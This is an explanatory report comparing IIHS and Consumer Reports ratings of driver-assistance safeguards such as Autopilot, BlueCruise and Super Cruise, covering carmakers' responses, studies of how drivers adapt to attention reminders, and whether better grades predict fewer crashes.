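Consumer Reports doesn't give software versions for these three systems, so some differences may come from software updates. This is less likely for Autopilot, because Consumer Reports finished its tests in August 2023, which was also before the recall.

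Consumer Reports judged BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, but IIHS gave it a poor grade and seventh place. The NTSB writes that both American raters judged it favourably, which does not fit the IIHS result. Most of the gap between the two raters comes from the IIHS category for safety features such as seat belts and emergency braking, which has no equivalent in the Consumer Reports ranking. Without that category, IIHS would also put BlueCruise ahead of Super Cruise.

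The two raters also disagree about how well Super Cruise monitors drivers. Consumer Reports gave it eight out of ten for engagement and found that it would not run with its camera covered, but IIHS rated its driver monitoring poor. IIHS also tests the system with the driver's face hidden, and Consumer Reports does not describe such a test. That may explain the difference, but so might the IIHS time limits or a change in software.

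The raters agree more closely on emergencies. IIHS gave only Super Cruise a good grade for emergency escalation, and Consumer Reports gave it the highest mark for dealing with an unresponsive driver. BlueCruise slowed to 6 mph (10 km/h) and then continued in its lane indefinitely without calling for help. IIHS counts this as an emergency slowdown, but gave BlueCruise only a marginal grade because the system lacked the other two measures.

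Autopilot's rating depends heavily on whether the rater gives credit for capability. Consumer Reports gave it nine out of ten for capabilities and three for engagement. By the estimated weights, about 40 of its 61 points came from capabilities. IIHS gives no points for good steering, so Autopilot finished near the bottom of the IIHS list.

Euro NCAP measured Tesla's capability, but the balance principle limited how much it could count towards the grade. The British consumer organisation Which?, in *Flaws in advanced driver assistance systems revealed by new car safety tests* (2020), called the Model 3's Moderate grade surprising for such an advanced car and attributed it to the requirement to keep the driver engaged. Consumer Reports had already found the same imbalance in 2018, when Tesla beat Cadillac's Super Cruise on capability but got the lowest possible score for engagement (Fortune,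 2018). The raters therefore largely agree on Autopilot's weakness but disagree on how far its strengths should compensate for it.

Eight systems appear on both American lists, if we count systems as the same when they share a name or are the maker's only entry on each list. Both raters put BlueCruise, Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 and the BMW and Mercedes-Benz systems above Autopilot, Volvo Pilot Assist and Highway Driving Assist 2.

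Two other pairs of ratings differ more, but the systems in each pair may not be the same. IIHS ranked Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link second of 14, while Consumer Reports ranked ProPILOT Assist, tested on a Nissan Rogue, 13th of 17. IIHS ranked Lexus's more basic system tenth, while Consumer Reports ranked the Toyota and Lexus system it tested fifth. Capability helps to explain both gaps. Consumer Reports gave the Toyota and Lexus system nine out of ten for capability and the Nissan system only seven, even though the Nissan system did better at keeping the driver engaged.

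The NTSB attributes the differences between raters to the lack of comprehensive guidelines for designing partial automation, and calls for an authoritative consensus. Agreed guidelines would help with questions such as how soon an alert should come, but they would not settle how much a buyer should value smooth steering in a car that is slow to notice a distracted driver.

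## How did carmakers respond to the ratings?

Most carmakers responded politely to the March 2024 grades, and a few disputed them. Any later change in a car's safeguards is hard to attribute to the ratings alone, and Tesla has since relaxed its monitoring of drivers. But carmakers do change their cars to score better in other IIHS tests, especially when an award depends on the result.

### What the companies said

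The table sorts the carmakers' first reactions, as reported in Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot, similar automated driving systems rated 'poor' by safety group* and Krisher's (2024) *Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, and more rated ‘poor’ in automated driving test ratings*.

| Reaction | Company | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Ford | It did not agree with the findings but would consider them in future updates. |
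| Different philosophy | BMW | It differed "philosophically" over how and when a car should monitor attention. |
| Objection to scope | Mercedes-Benz | The tests did not assess how well the systems perform, but it took the results very seriously. |
| Promised redesign | Genesis | It was quickly improving its system and adding an in-cabin camera. |
| Support | GM | Such ratings are important for "more robust and unified safeguards". |
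| Support | Volvo | It was happy to see proposals for reducing overreliance and misuse. |
| No clear position | Nissan | It was evaluating the results and would keep working with IIHS. |
| No clear position | Toyota (Lexus) | It considers third-party tests, such as those for Top Safety Pick. |
| Silence | Tesla | It did not reply. |

Companies could express support for the ratings without committing to anything. Volvo, whose system had 125 demerits, promised no changes in its statement. Toyota, which had the best result, discussed IIHS's Top Safety Pick award instead of its own safeguard grade. But Harkey told Krisher that carmakers were already preparing changes, and that many of these needed only a software update.

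### Were the objections fair?

Ford defended BlueCruise by saying that it monitors drivers and warns them repeatedly. IIHS had largely agreed with that, but it gave BlueCruise most of its demerits over safety features, which Ford's defence did not address.

Two years later, the NTSB criticised BlueCruise for one of the same faults. It found that drivers could switch off emergency braking while using the system, which removes a layer of protection when their attention may be low. However, neither driver in the two fatal crashes had switched it off, so the crashes do not show that this fault has caused deaths.

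The NTSB also found a weakness in Ford's driver monitoring that the IIHS tests had not exposed. On 3 March 2024, nine days before IIHS published its grades, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise drove through a 45 mph (72 km/h) work zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph (116 km/h). It hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The investigators blamed several factors, including the Ford driver's impairment, her speed and her probable phone use. A cabin camera image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object, which the investigators judged to be at the top of the steering wheel.

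The investigators tested whether the car could have noticed a phone there by putting another driver in the same position in the same model. Whenever he looked at a phone on top of the wheel, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. So IIHS's rating of Ford's driver monitoring was, if anything, generous.

BMW complained that IIHS had tested only one function of one system. BMW also sells a more advanced hands-free system that watches the driver with a camera. The complaint is a fair reason not to judge the whole brand by one grade, but the grade still applies to the system that IIHS tested in the X1.

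BMW's main argument was that its own tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the camera in the X1, whose system requires hands on the wheel and relies on sensors in the wheel. That claim is hard to judge without the test data. A driver can hold the wheel with one hand and read a phone in the other, which a wheel sensor cannot detect. But the Ford crashes show that a camera does not guarantee attention either.

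This disagreement does not explain BMW's poor grade. The system had 65 demerits, and perfect driver monitoring would have left it with 50, one too many for a marginal grade. It received more demerits, 30, for slow attention reminders. The driver's hands are off the wheel in that test, which BMW's sensors can detect, so BMW could have avoided those demerits without a camera by alerting the driver sooner. That would have raised its grade to marginal.

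Mercedes-Benz was right that IIHS does not test performance. A buyer might well take a "poor" rating to mean that the car steers badly, even though Consumer Reports had given the Mercedes-Benz system full marks for capability. But good performance does not make up for weak safeguards, and it may make strong ones more necessary. The NTSB cites research in which the newer generation of one carmaker's system steered for longer without interruption than the older one, and its drivers spent considerably more time on other activities. The objection is a good reason to publish a performance grade alongside the safeguard grade, but neither should offset the other.

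### What changed in the cars

Genesis made the most specific promise. Carrier Management reported that the GV80, due in the United States in spring 2024, would be the first Genesis with a camera that monitors the driver's face and eyes during assisted driving. Other models would get the camera over the following months and years.

The ratings may have contributed to Genesis's decision to add a camera, since IIHS had announced its plans in January 2022. But Genesis must have designed the camera well before it saw its grades, and it had other reasons to add one, such as the European Union's new rule on distraction warnings. In the United States, the NTSB had already urged six carmakers that judged attention only by steering force to find a better method, and it considered five of their responses acceptable.

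A camera alone would not have raised Genesis's ratings above poor, because both of its systems had also failed every safety feature test.

Ford's answer to the NTSB in 2026 resembled its answer to IIHS in 2024. The NTSB recommended that in new vehicles Ford should:

- warn drivers who repeatedly glance away from the road
- distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it
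- shorten the time before alerts
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running
- set tighter limits on speeding, because the speed-limit feature can allow up to 20 mph (32 km/h) over the limit.

According to Shepardson, Ford said it would take these recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. The NTSB evidently thought the emergency braking fault still needed fixing two years after IIHS penalised it.

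IIHS rated GM's Super Cruise marginal on the 2023–24 GMC Sierra. It has not published a newer grade, so the ratings don't show whether GM has since improved its driver monitoring.

Tesla tightened its safeguards before the ratings came out. In December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make sure drivers pay attention when using Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The recall followed an agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, so it cannot be credited to IIHS. Harkey said in March 2024 that IIHS would test the updated software, but the IIHS ratings page listed no new Tesla results in January 2026.

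### Tesla's looser monitoring

In August 2025, Tesla and its representatives said that an update to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the more capable of its two systems, would "reduce the need for driver attention" and promised fewer "nags" (attention reminders). Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects investigation office, quoted both statements in a letter to the company. She was concerned about a feature that recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. A drowsy driver may be unable to supervise the car, so the feature could encourage overreliance.

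In early November, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers "text and drive" within a month or two, Electrek reported. A month later, a driver noticed that the latest version of Full Self-Driving let drivers look at a phone for long periods. Musk confirmed that drivers could text, depending on the surrounding traffic, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly all US states (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Tesla still tells owners to stay attentive.

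Musk did not say how long a driver may look down, so it is unclear whether the new software would still earn the acceptable grade for attention reminders that FSD received in 2024. That grade requires an alert within 15 seconds. Unless the new software is tested, Tesla can relax its reminders and keep the old grade.

In September 2026, NBC News reported finding 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise distracted. One owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. Some owners fool the camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). The videos cannot show how common this is. They also do not show that looser monitoring caused it, since 26 of them date from before 2026.

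After the NBC report, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera covered or the driver wearing sunglasses. He also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". The message encourages them to use more automation, when an attention reminder should direct them back to the road.

NHTSA has two wider investigations of FSD, each covering around three million cars, but they mainly concern traffic violations and poor visibility.

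European regulators had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval before it could offer FSD in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment. Drivers in the Netherlands must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using it. Five more EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval. But Popa reports that the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so buyers cannot use it to compare cars.

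### Why the safeguard grades carry little weight

A carmaker that improves its safeguards currently has little to gain from IIHS, because the company cannot show buyers a better result without a retest. None of the headlines IIHS (2026) published from May to October announced new safeguard grades.

A poor grade does not stop a carmaker from winning an award either. IIHS graded the partial automation in the 2023–24 BMW X1 poor, but the X1 received a Top Safety Pick+ in July 2026, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). BMW may have improved the system in between, but the award did not require it to.

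Carmakers can respond differently when an award is at stake, as Nissan did with the Kicks, a small SUV. The version redesigned for 2025 earned a poor rating in a frontal crash test that emphasises protecting rear passengers. Nissan changed the rear seat belts in June 2026, and cars built after that month earn a good rating in the test. In October, IIHS (2026) gave those cars a Top Safety Pick award.

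The award rules gave Nissan a clear reason to act. The Kicks had good ratings in all the other tests that the basic award requires, so the crash test was the only obstacle. IIHS had also just raised the rating required in this test from acceptable in 2025 to good in 2026. This doesn't prove why Nissan changed the belts, but Kia made a similar change in the same month. It replaced the Telluride's marginal-rated headlights with good-rated ones, and only Tellurides built after June 2026 qualify for the award.

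Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal safeguard grade by one demerit, but fixing that problem would not have earned the company an award.

IIHS says progress in vehicle safety accelerated after it introduced its awards in 2005 (IIHS). It also estimates that improvements prompted by its crash tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives since 1995 (IIHS (2026)). Both claims are the institute's assessment of its own work, but carmakers did fix specific faults in the Kicks and the Telluride before each model won an award.

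### The emergency braking commitment

Carmakers have also acted together without an award or a legal requirement. In a 2016 commitment negotiated with IIHS and NHTSA, 20 companies each promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) by 2023. The target would extend to vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), including large pickups and vans, by 2026.

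All 20 carmakers met the first target, and Stellantis was the last to meet the second, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The federal rule on emergency braking is taking much longer. It was due to apply in 2029, but in late November 2026 NHTSA said it was seeking to postpone the rule until 2031.

But the companies had agreed to a low standard. IIHS tested the braking at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h). A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of the two tests, or by 5 mph (8 km/h) in both. A car could start at 25 mph, hit the target at 15 mph and still pass. The federal rule requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Many current systems far exceed the 2016 standard, which IIHS attributes partly to the tougher tests it has introduced since.

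The commitment gave every company the same measurable target and a deadline. It also meant that no company had to bear the cost while its rivals waited. The safeguard ratings set out detailed criteria, but companies have no deadline for meeting them and have not jointly promised to do so.

A similar commitment for partial automation could start with a single rule, that the system will not run while emergency braking is off. Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist 2.0 already met it in 2024. A rule on attention reminders would be harder to agree on because BMW and Tesla differ so much from IIHS.

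### Designing to the test

If a rating does matter to carmakers, they may improve what the test measures and neglect the rest. For decades, IIHS's original frontal crash test assessed only the front seats. Carmakers made those much safer, but injury data eventually showed that deaths had become more common in the back, as WBHM's *Back seats aren’t as safe as they should be* describes. IIHS then added rear-seat protection to the test, which is why the Kicks did badly at first.

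Another IIHS crash test hits only one front corner of the car. The institute introduced it for the driver's side in 2012 and for the passenger's side in 2017 (IIHS). For five years, a carmaker could have strengthened only the driver's side without losing any points.

The safeguard tests have similar gaps. For example, BlueCruise loses no points for letting brief glances restart its timer. BlueCruise came out in 2021, before IIHS announced its ratings, so Ford did not design the timer to pass this test. But a company that cared only about its grade would have no reason to fix the timer.

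Fixed time limits also encourage carmakers to make only minimal changes. Nissan's hands-on system could earn a good grade for attention reminders by giving its third alert just over a second sooner. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a distracted driver would still travel more than 600 metres before that alert.

A test can also become too easy to be useful. In 1995, only 3% of head restraints got a good IIHS rating for their geometry. By 2022, almost every new car earned the top rating in the institute's later head restraint test, so IIHS dropped the test, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*. A government standard had guaranteed most of that result since 2010, so the ratings explain only part of the improvement.

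IIHS has usually dealt with these problems by making its tests harder. In 2024, for instance, it began testing emergency braking at higher speeds and with motorcycles and lorry trailers as targets. The Ford crashes suggest that the safeguard ratings should also test for repeated short glances away from the road and for a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Euro NCAP already includes both in its definition of distraction.

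## Do the safeguards that ratings reward keep drivers attentive?

Attention reminders reliably get drivers to do what the car's sensors check for, such as turning the wheel slightly or looking up. Whether drivers then pay attention to the road is much less certain. In two month-long studies, people learned to satisfy the sensor checks while continuing to do other things. However, the studies are small, the cars are now old, and IIHS, which helped to run both studies, has an interest in defending its own ratings.

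### Adapting to Tesla's reminders

The most detailed evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of 14 people (12 men) who each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all received about 90 minutes of training first.

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the central screen showed a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. After up to 15 seconds without a response, the car added a tone, then more insistent tones. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Until then, the driver could stop the warnings by nudging the wheel, turning a scroll button on it or pressing a stalk.

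These reminders would usually have been too slow for a good IIHS grade, but the lockout is a feature that IIHS rewards.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,600 km) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders. All but 72 of the reminders ended before the first tone, and 16 of those 72 ended in a lockout.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that did not escalate, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
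| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a reminder that did not escalate | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Reminders that did not escalate became 26% more frequent, while escalations became 64% less frequent. The second figure is less certain because there were few escalations, and the true decrease could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

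Drivers' behaviour around the reminders got worse over the same period. The researchers examined video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. The share of this time that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving was nine points higher, though this category includes talking to passengers as well as eating and handling a phone. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder stopped.

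The change in where drivers looked is less clear. The share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by nine percentage points, but the share spent looking at the central screen fell by eight, so their total time with eyes off the road hardly changed.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and did other things between them. Their lapses in attention became more frequent but shorter. That could be an improvement, because crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

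The wheel sensor was a poor guide to attention. About half of the reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, because a resting hand doesn't turn it. In about 3% of cases, drivers stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand.

The reminders even drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road, windows and mirrors 77% of the time before a reminder that did not escalate, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The figure fell during the reminder because many drivers looked at the screen where the message appeared. Drivers usually nudged the wheel when reminded, but afterwards they did not look at the road any more than before. Harkey said that drivers trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that. People might likewise answer an AI agent's approval prompts without paying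 attention.

The study covers only the time around reminders, so it does not show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. Nearly a third of the recordings of reminders that did not escalate lacked usable data on where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Tesla has since added camera monitoring, so its current drivers may behave differently.

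### Do lockouts deter misuse?

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three weeks. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that lockouts are effective deterrents, both at the time and later. But 12 of the 16 lockouts happened to one driver, so the trend mostly reflects that driver's behavior. The study also had no drivers using Autopilot without lockouts, so the decline may instead reflect how quickly drivers learned to respond to the alerts that precede a lockout.

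Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds. They may not have noticed or understood the message, but Autopilot stayed off. A lockout can therefore limit misuse on that trip even if the driver learns nothing from it.

Mueller and colleagues also argue that lockouts will not affect people who use the system properly, but that depends on the sensor's accuracy. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts, and in eight of these a hand was on the wheel when the alerts began. These drivers ignored increasingly urgent alerts, but a more accurate sensor might not have triggered the alerts at all.

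A survey of owners offers no evidence that lockouts alone are enough to keep drivers attentive. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* compares users of Autopilot, GM's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Only Autopilot and Super Cruise had a lockout, yet their users were more likely than ProPILOT Assist users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. The lockouts probably didn't cause this difference, since Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and the cars attract different kinds of buyers.

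### Distraction with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Unlike the Tesla study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared partly automated driving with ordinary driving. It studied Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also requires hands on the wheel. Twenty-nine people in the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The researchers recorded how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone, used the car's controls or did other things that occupied their eyes and hands. The analysis covered only driving on motorways and similar roads at more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

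Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The first update kept lane centering active in more places, such as curves and tunnels. The second strengthened the reminders to hold the wheel by adding a picture of two hands, a change of colour from amber to red, and repeating tones that became more urgent. The researchers therefore analysed the drivers in three groups. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on distracting activities.

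| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Drivers in the first two groups were careful with Pilot Assist at first, but their distraction more than tripled in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. That widely quoted figure covers only the nine drivers in this group, and it counts time spent holding a phone or pressing buttons on the steering wheel as distraction.

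The study only partly supports IIHS's summary that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two weeks, two of the groups were distracted less often with it. Even in the last two weeks, the difference in the first group was small enough to be due to chance.

The group with the strongest reminders was also the most distracted, but that does not show that the reminders failed. The researchers had recruited frequent highway drivers for this group, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. They used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours in total, compared with about three hours in each of the other groups. Reagan said the team could not tell whether the software changes had caused the differences.

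The stronger reminders may still have affected how people held the wheel. In the last two weeks, hands-off spells with Pilot Assist lasted about four seconds on average in the third group, compared with 11 seconds in the first. Volvo's representatives thought the shorter spells fit the purpose of the updates. If they are right, the new reminders shortened the hands-off spells that the wheel sensor could detect but did not prevent distraction, which the sensor could not detect.

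The second group shows most clearly that drivers can hold the wheel without paying attention. In the last two weeks, its drivers always had at least one hand on the wheel when using Pilot Assist, yet they were distracted for a quarter of that time, nearly all of it by activities such as eating and grooming. A system that checked only for hands on the wheel would not have warned them. However, this result comes from just over half an hour of driving, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

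IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) also covers Pilot Assist, but it describes the same ten people as the first group, so it isn't separate evidence. It first reported that they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. IIHS later found errors in how the video had been coded and raised this to more than three times. It also said they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the 2024 analysis, a figure of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, and the increase over the month is closer to tenfold. Either estimate of the increase rests on little data, because the group drove with Pilot Assist for only about an hour in the last two weeks, with less than four minutes of hands-off time.

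Not all research finds that automation makes drivers more distracted. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. They drove 70,384 miles (113,000 km) with both steering and speed control active, nearly six times the distance in the Tesla study. They did other things while driving, but the automation did not make them do so more, and their behaviour was consistent with active supervision.

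Experience with partial automation can also be associated with better awareness. In an IIHS experiment described by InsideEVs, drivers unexpectedly encountered a toy bear. Drivers already familiar with partial automation were the most aware of the bear when they had the system on. Newcomers with the system on were less aware of it than newcomers driving without it. Regular users may have learned to use their spare attention to watch the traffic, or more observant drivers may be more likely to become regular users.

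The larger NHTSA study is a good reason not to treat the Volvo percentages as typical. But the studies the NTSB cited found more distraction, so the risk is real even if its size varies between drivers and systems.

### Shared steering

IIHS and Euro NCAP also reward shared steering, hoping that drivers who regularly steer will be more prepared to act. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, an online survey of 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles who used partial automation at least sometimes.

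The owners watched three videos filmed from the driver's position, with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup with a trailer that was driving on the line between the lanes. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car overtook them. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel. The survey did not measure what they actually did when driving.

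Owners of systems with shared steering were 36% more likely than other owners to choose steering to one side on the clear road, 26% more likely when passing the steady pickup and 29% more likely when passing the swerving one. They were also 40% less likely to say they would pass the steady pickup with no hands on the wheel, and 48% less likely to say so for the swerving one. On the clear road, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in hands-off driving.

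The percentages for hands-off driving sound large because few people in any group chose that answer.

| System | Lane centering when the driver steers | No hands, steady pickup | No hands, swerving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | 4% | 3% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | 7% | 7% |
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | 8% | 9% |
| GM Super Cruise | Switches off until the car is centred again | 10% | 11% |

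Ford owners' answers were closer to Tesla owners' than to Nissan owners', although Ford and Nissan both offer shared steering. Much of the difference may therefore come from something other than shared steering, either in Nissans or in the people who buy them. The researchers accounted for how often owners normally drove hands-free, but they acknowledge that people who choose different cars may differ in other ways.

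In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may avoid steering if they have to reactivate the system each time they do. But most owners in all four groups thought their lane centering stayed on when they steered, including those whose systems switched off. Mueller answers that the design can influence people without their realising it. That is possible, but establishing it would require observations of real driving. For now, the evidence fits the modest weight IIHS gives shared steering.

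### What a camera can and cannot detect

A camera can detect a driver who looks down, but it measures only where the eyes appear to point. The NTSB found that the Ford driver in San Antonio received two alerts to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. A driver has to look back at the road to end such an alert, but he was soon looking at the infotainment screen. Each of his glances at it in the last five seconds before the crash was shorter than NHTSA's recommended two-second maximum for using in-car screens. He later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

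The driver in Philadelphia had also received an alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her as looking towards the windshield, but it could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at a phone in the same direction. Investigations like these start from a crash, so they cannot show how often the same alerts helped other drivers look up in time to avoid one.

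Drivers seem willing to accept cameras. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 3,500 owners of cars with DriverFocus, a camera system that works whether or not any automation is on. About 87% kept it on for most or all drives, and 64% of those who used it said it made them safer drivers. But people are poor judges of their own attention. Some owners complained that alerts were false alarms when they had been looking away from the road to adjust the radio or navigation system. So the survey is better evidence that people will tolerate camera monitoring than that it makes them attentive.

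None of these studies tests the differences that separate a good grade from a poor one. In the Tesla study, for example, all the drivers had the same type of reminders. Mueller and colleagues suspect that earlier alerts and faster escalation would leave less time for distraction, but they say this needs further testing. The IIHS time limits are based on the same reasoning. A direct test would randomly assign drivers to faster or slower alerts and track where they looked between alerts and how quickly they responded. Finding out whether faster alerts also make driving safer would require crash data.

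NHTSA is planning experiments that could help. *Driver Monitoring System (DMS) in SAE L2 Driver Support Systems* (NHTSA, 2025) proposes a study of how drivers interact with partial automation that monitors them. The agency was still seeking approval for it in April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA also plans to recruit 48 people to test a monitoring system that would combine the driver's gaze and heart rate with the car's position in its lane and the time left before a possible collision. Such a system could treat a two-second glance at a screen differently on an empty road than behind a stopped car.

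## Do better-rated safeguards lead to fewer crashes?

No published study appears to have tested whether cars with better safeguard grades crash less often. Cars with good grades in crash tests and headlight tests do have fewer deaths or crashes, so ratings can predict safety on the road. But attention tests are less directly related to crashes, and studies of partial automation have found no convincing evidence that it makes driving safer or more dangerous.

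The claim that safeguard ratings prevent crashes has three links:

- The ratings lead carmakers to improve their safeguards.
- The improved safeguards make drivers more attentive.
- The extra attention prevents crashes.

The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others. Carmakers change their cars to win IIHS awards, but the safeguard grades don't count towards those awards. Reminders get drivers to look up or touch the wheel, but drivers adapt to them. The link between attention and crashes has better support, since the NTSB cites research in which drivers who did other things at the wheel had a higher crash risk. We can't tell from that research how many crashes an earlier alert would prevent in a car that is already steering and braking for itself.

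A safeguard also prevents fewer crashes overall if only some carmakers adopt it. Suppose a design prevents 20% of the crashes that happen with the automation on. If ratings persuaded carmakers that account for half of those crashes to adopt it, the total number of such crashes would fall by only 10%.

Ratings can help a buyer choose between two existing cars if the better-rated car keeps its driver more attentive and that attention prevents crashes. This is true even if ratings don't lead carmakers to change their designs.

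### Ratings that predict deaths and crashes

Several older IIHS ratings have passed this kind of check. The table shows how cars with better grades compare with cars graded poor.

| IIHS test | Outcome | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side crash | Driver deaths in left-side crashes | 49% lower | 64% lower | 70% lower |
| Front corner crash, driver's side | Driver deaths in frontal crashes | 5% lower (may be chance) | 11% lower | 12% lower |
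| Headlights | Single-vehicle crashes at night | – | About 15% lower | – |

The side-crash figures come from *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, which accounted for differences between drivers and between vehicles. All the cars had side airbags, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011), so the airbags alone cannot explain the gap. The strength of a car's structure was most closely related to survival. The researchers also counted deaths per registered vehicle and got similar results, which suggests that the better-rated cars weren't simply crashing less often.

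*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that the front corner test had a much smaller effect. One likely reason is that the test imitates only crashes that hit the corner of the car, while the study counted deaths in all frontal crashes, so any benefit in corner crashes is diluted. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) adds that virtually all cars already had good ratings in the institute's older frontal test when it introduced this one, so carmakers had probably already made the easier improvements.

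Dilution would be a bigger problem for the safeguard ratings, because most crashes happen when partial automation is off.

### Why an attention test is further from a crash

In a side-crash test, a barrier hits the car and a dummy records the forces. The car's structure will respond in much the same way on the road, whoever is driving. The main uncertainty is how closely the test resembles real crashes.

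An attention test stops much earlier in the sequence of events that can lead to a crash. IIHS measures how soon the alerts begin and how they escalate. To avoid a crash, the driver must then notice the alert, look up, recognise the danger and brake or steer in time. Even if the driver never responds, there is usually no harm, because most lapses happen when nothing is in the way. The test driver is also an engineer following instructions, while an owner has months to learn how much inattention the system allows.

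Researchers can check side-crash ratings by looking at who survived crashes that have already happened. But safeguards are supposed to prevent crashes, so to check their ratings, researchers also need to know how far people drove with the automation on, and on what roads.

Headlight ratings are a more encouraging precedent. Cars with headlights rated acceptable have about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with headlights rated poor, according to IIHS (2024). Like safeguards, headlights work only through the driver, who has to see the bend and steer round it, and who could cancel out the benefit of better lights by driving faster. The comparison is limited because headlights help drivers do something they are already trying to do, whereas an attention reminder has to interrupt something they would rather be doing.

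### Does partial automation itself prevent crashes?

The closest studies of crashes compare cars with and without partial automation. They do not compare strong safeguards with weak ones, but they show what crash data can and cannot detect.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, analyses insurance claims. The results in its *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) looked promising at first. Among 2017–18 Nissan Rogues, cars with ProPILOT Assist had 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, after allowing for their other safety features. They also had 28% to 43% fewer injury claims, depending on the type of insurance. HLDI wrote that early evidence showed the system was preventing crashes.

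But only one of those reductions, for one type of injury insurance, was statistically significant. Cars with ProPILOT Assist made up just 2% of the insured time in the study. HLDI warned that it might be premature to credit lane centering for the reductions, because its earlier studies had found no consistent benefit from features that keep a car in its lane.

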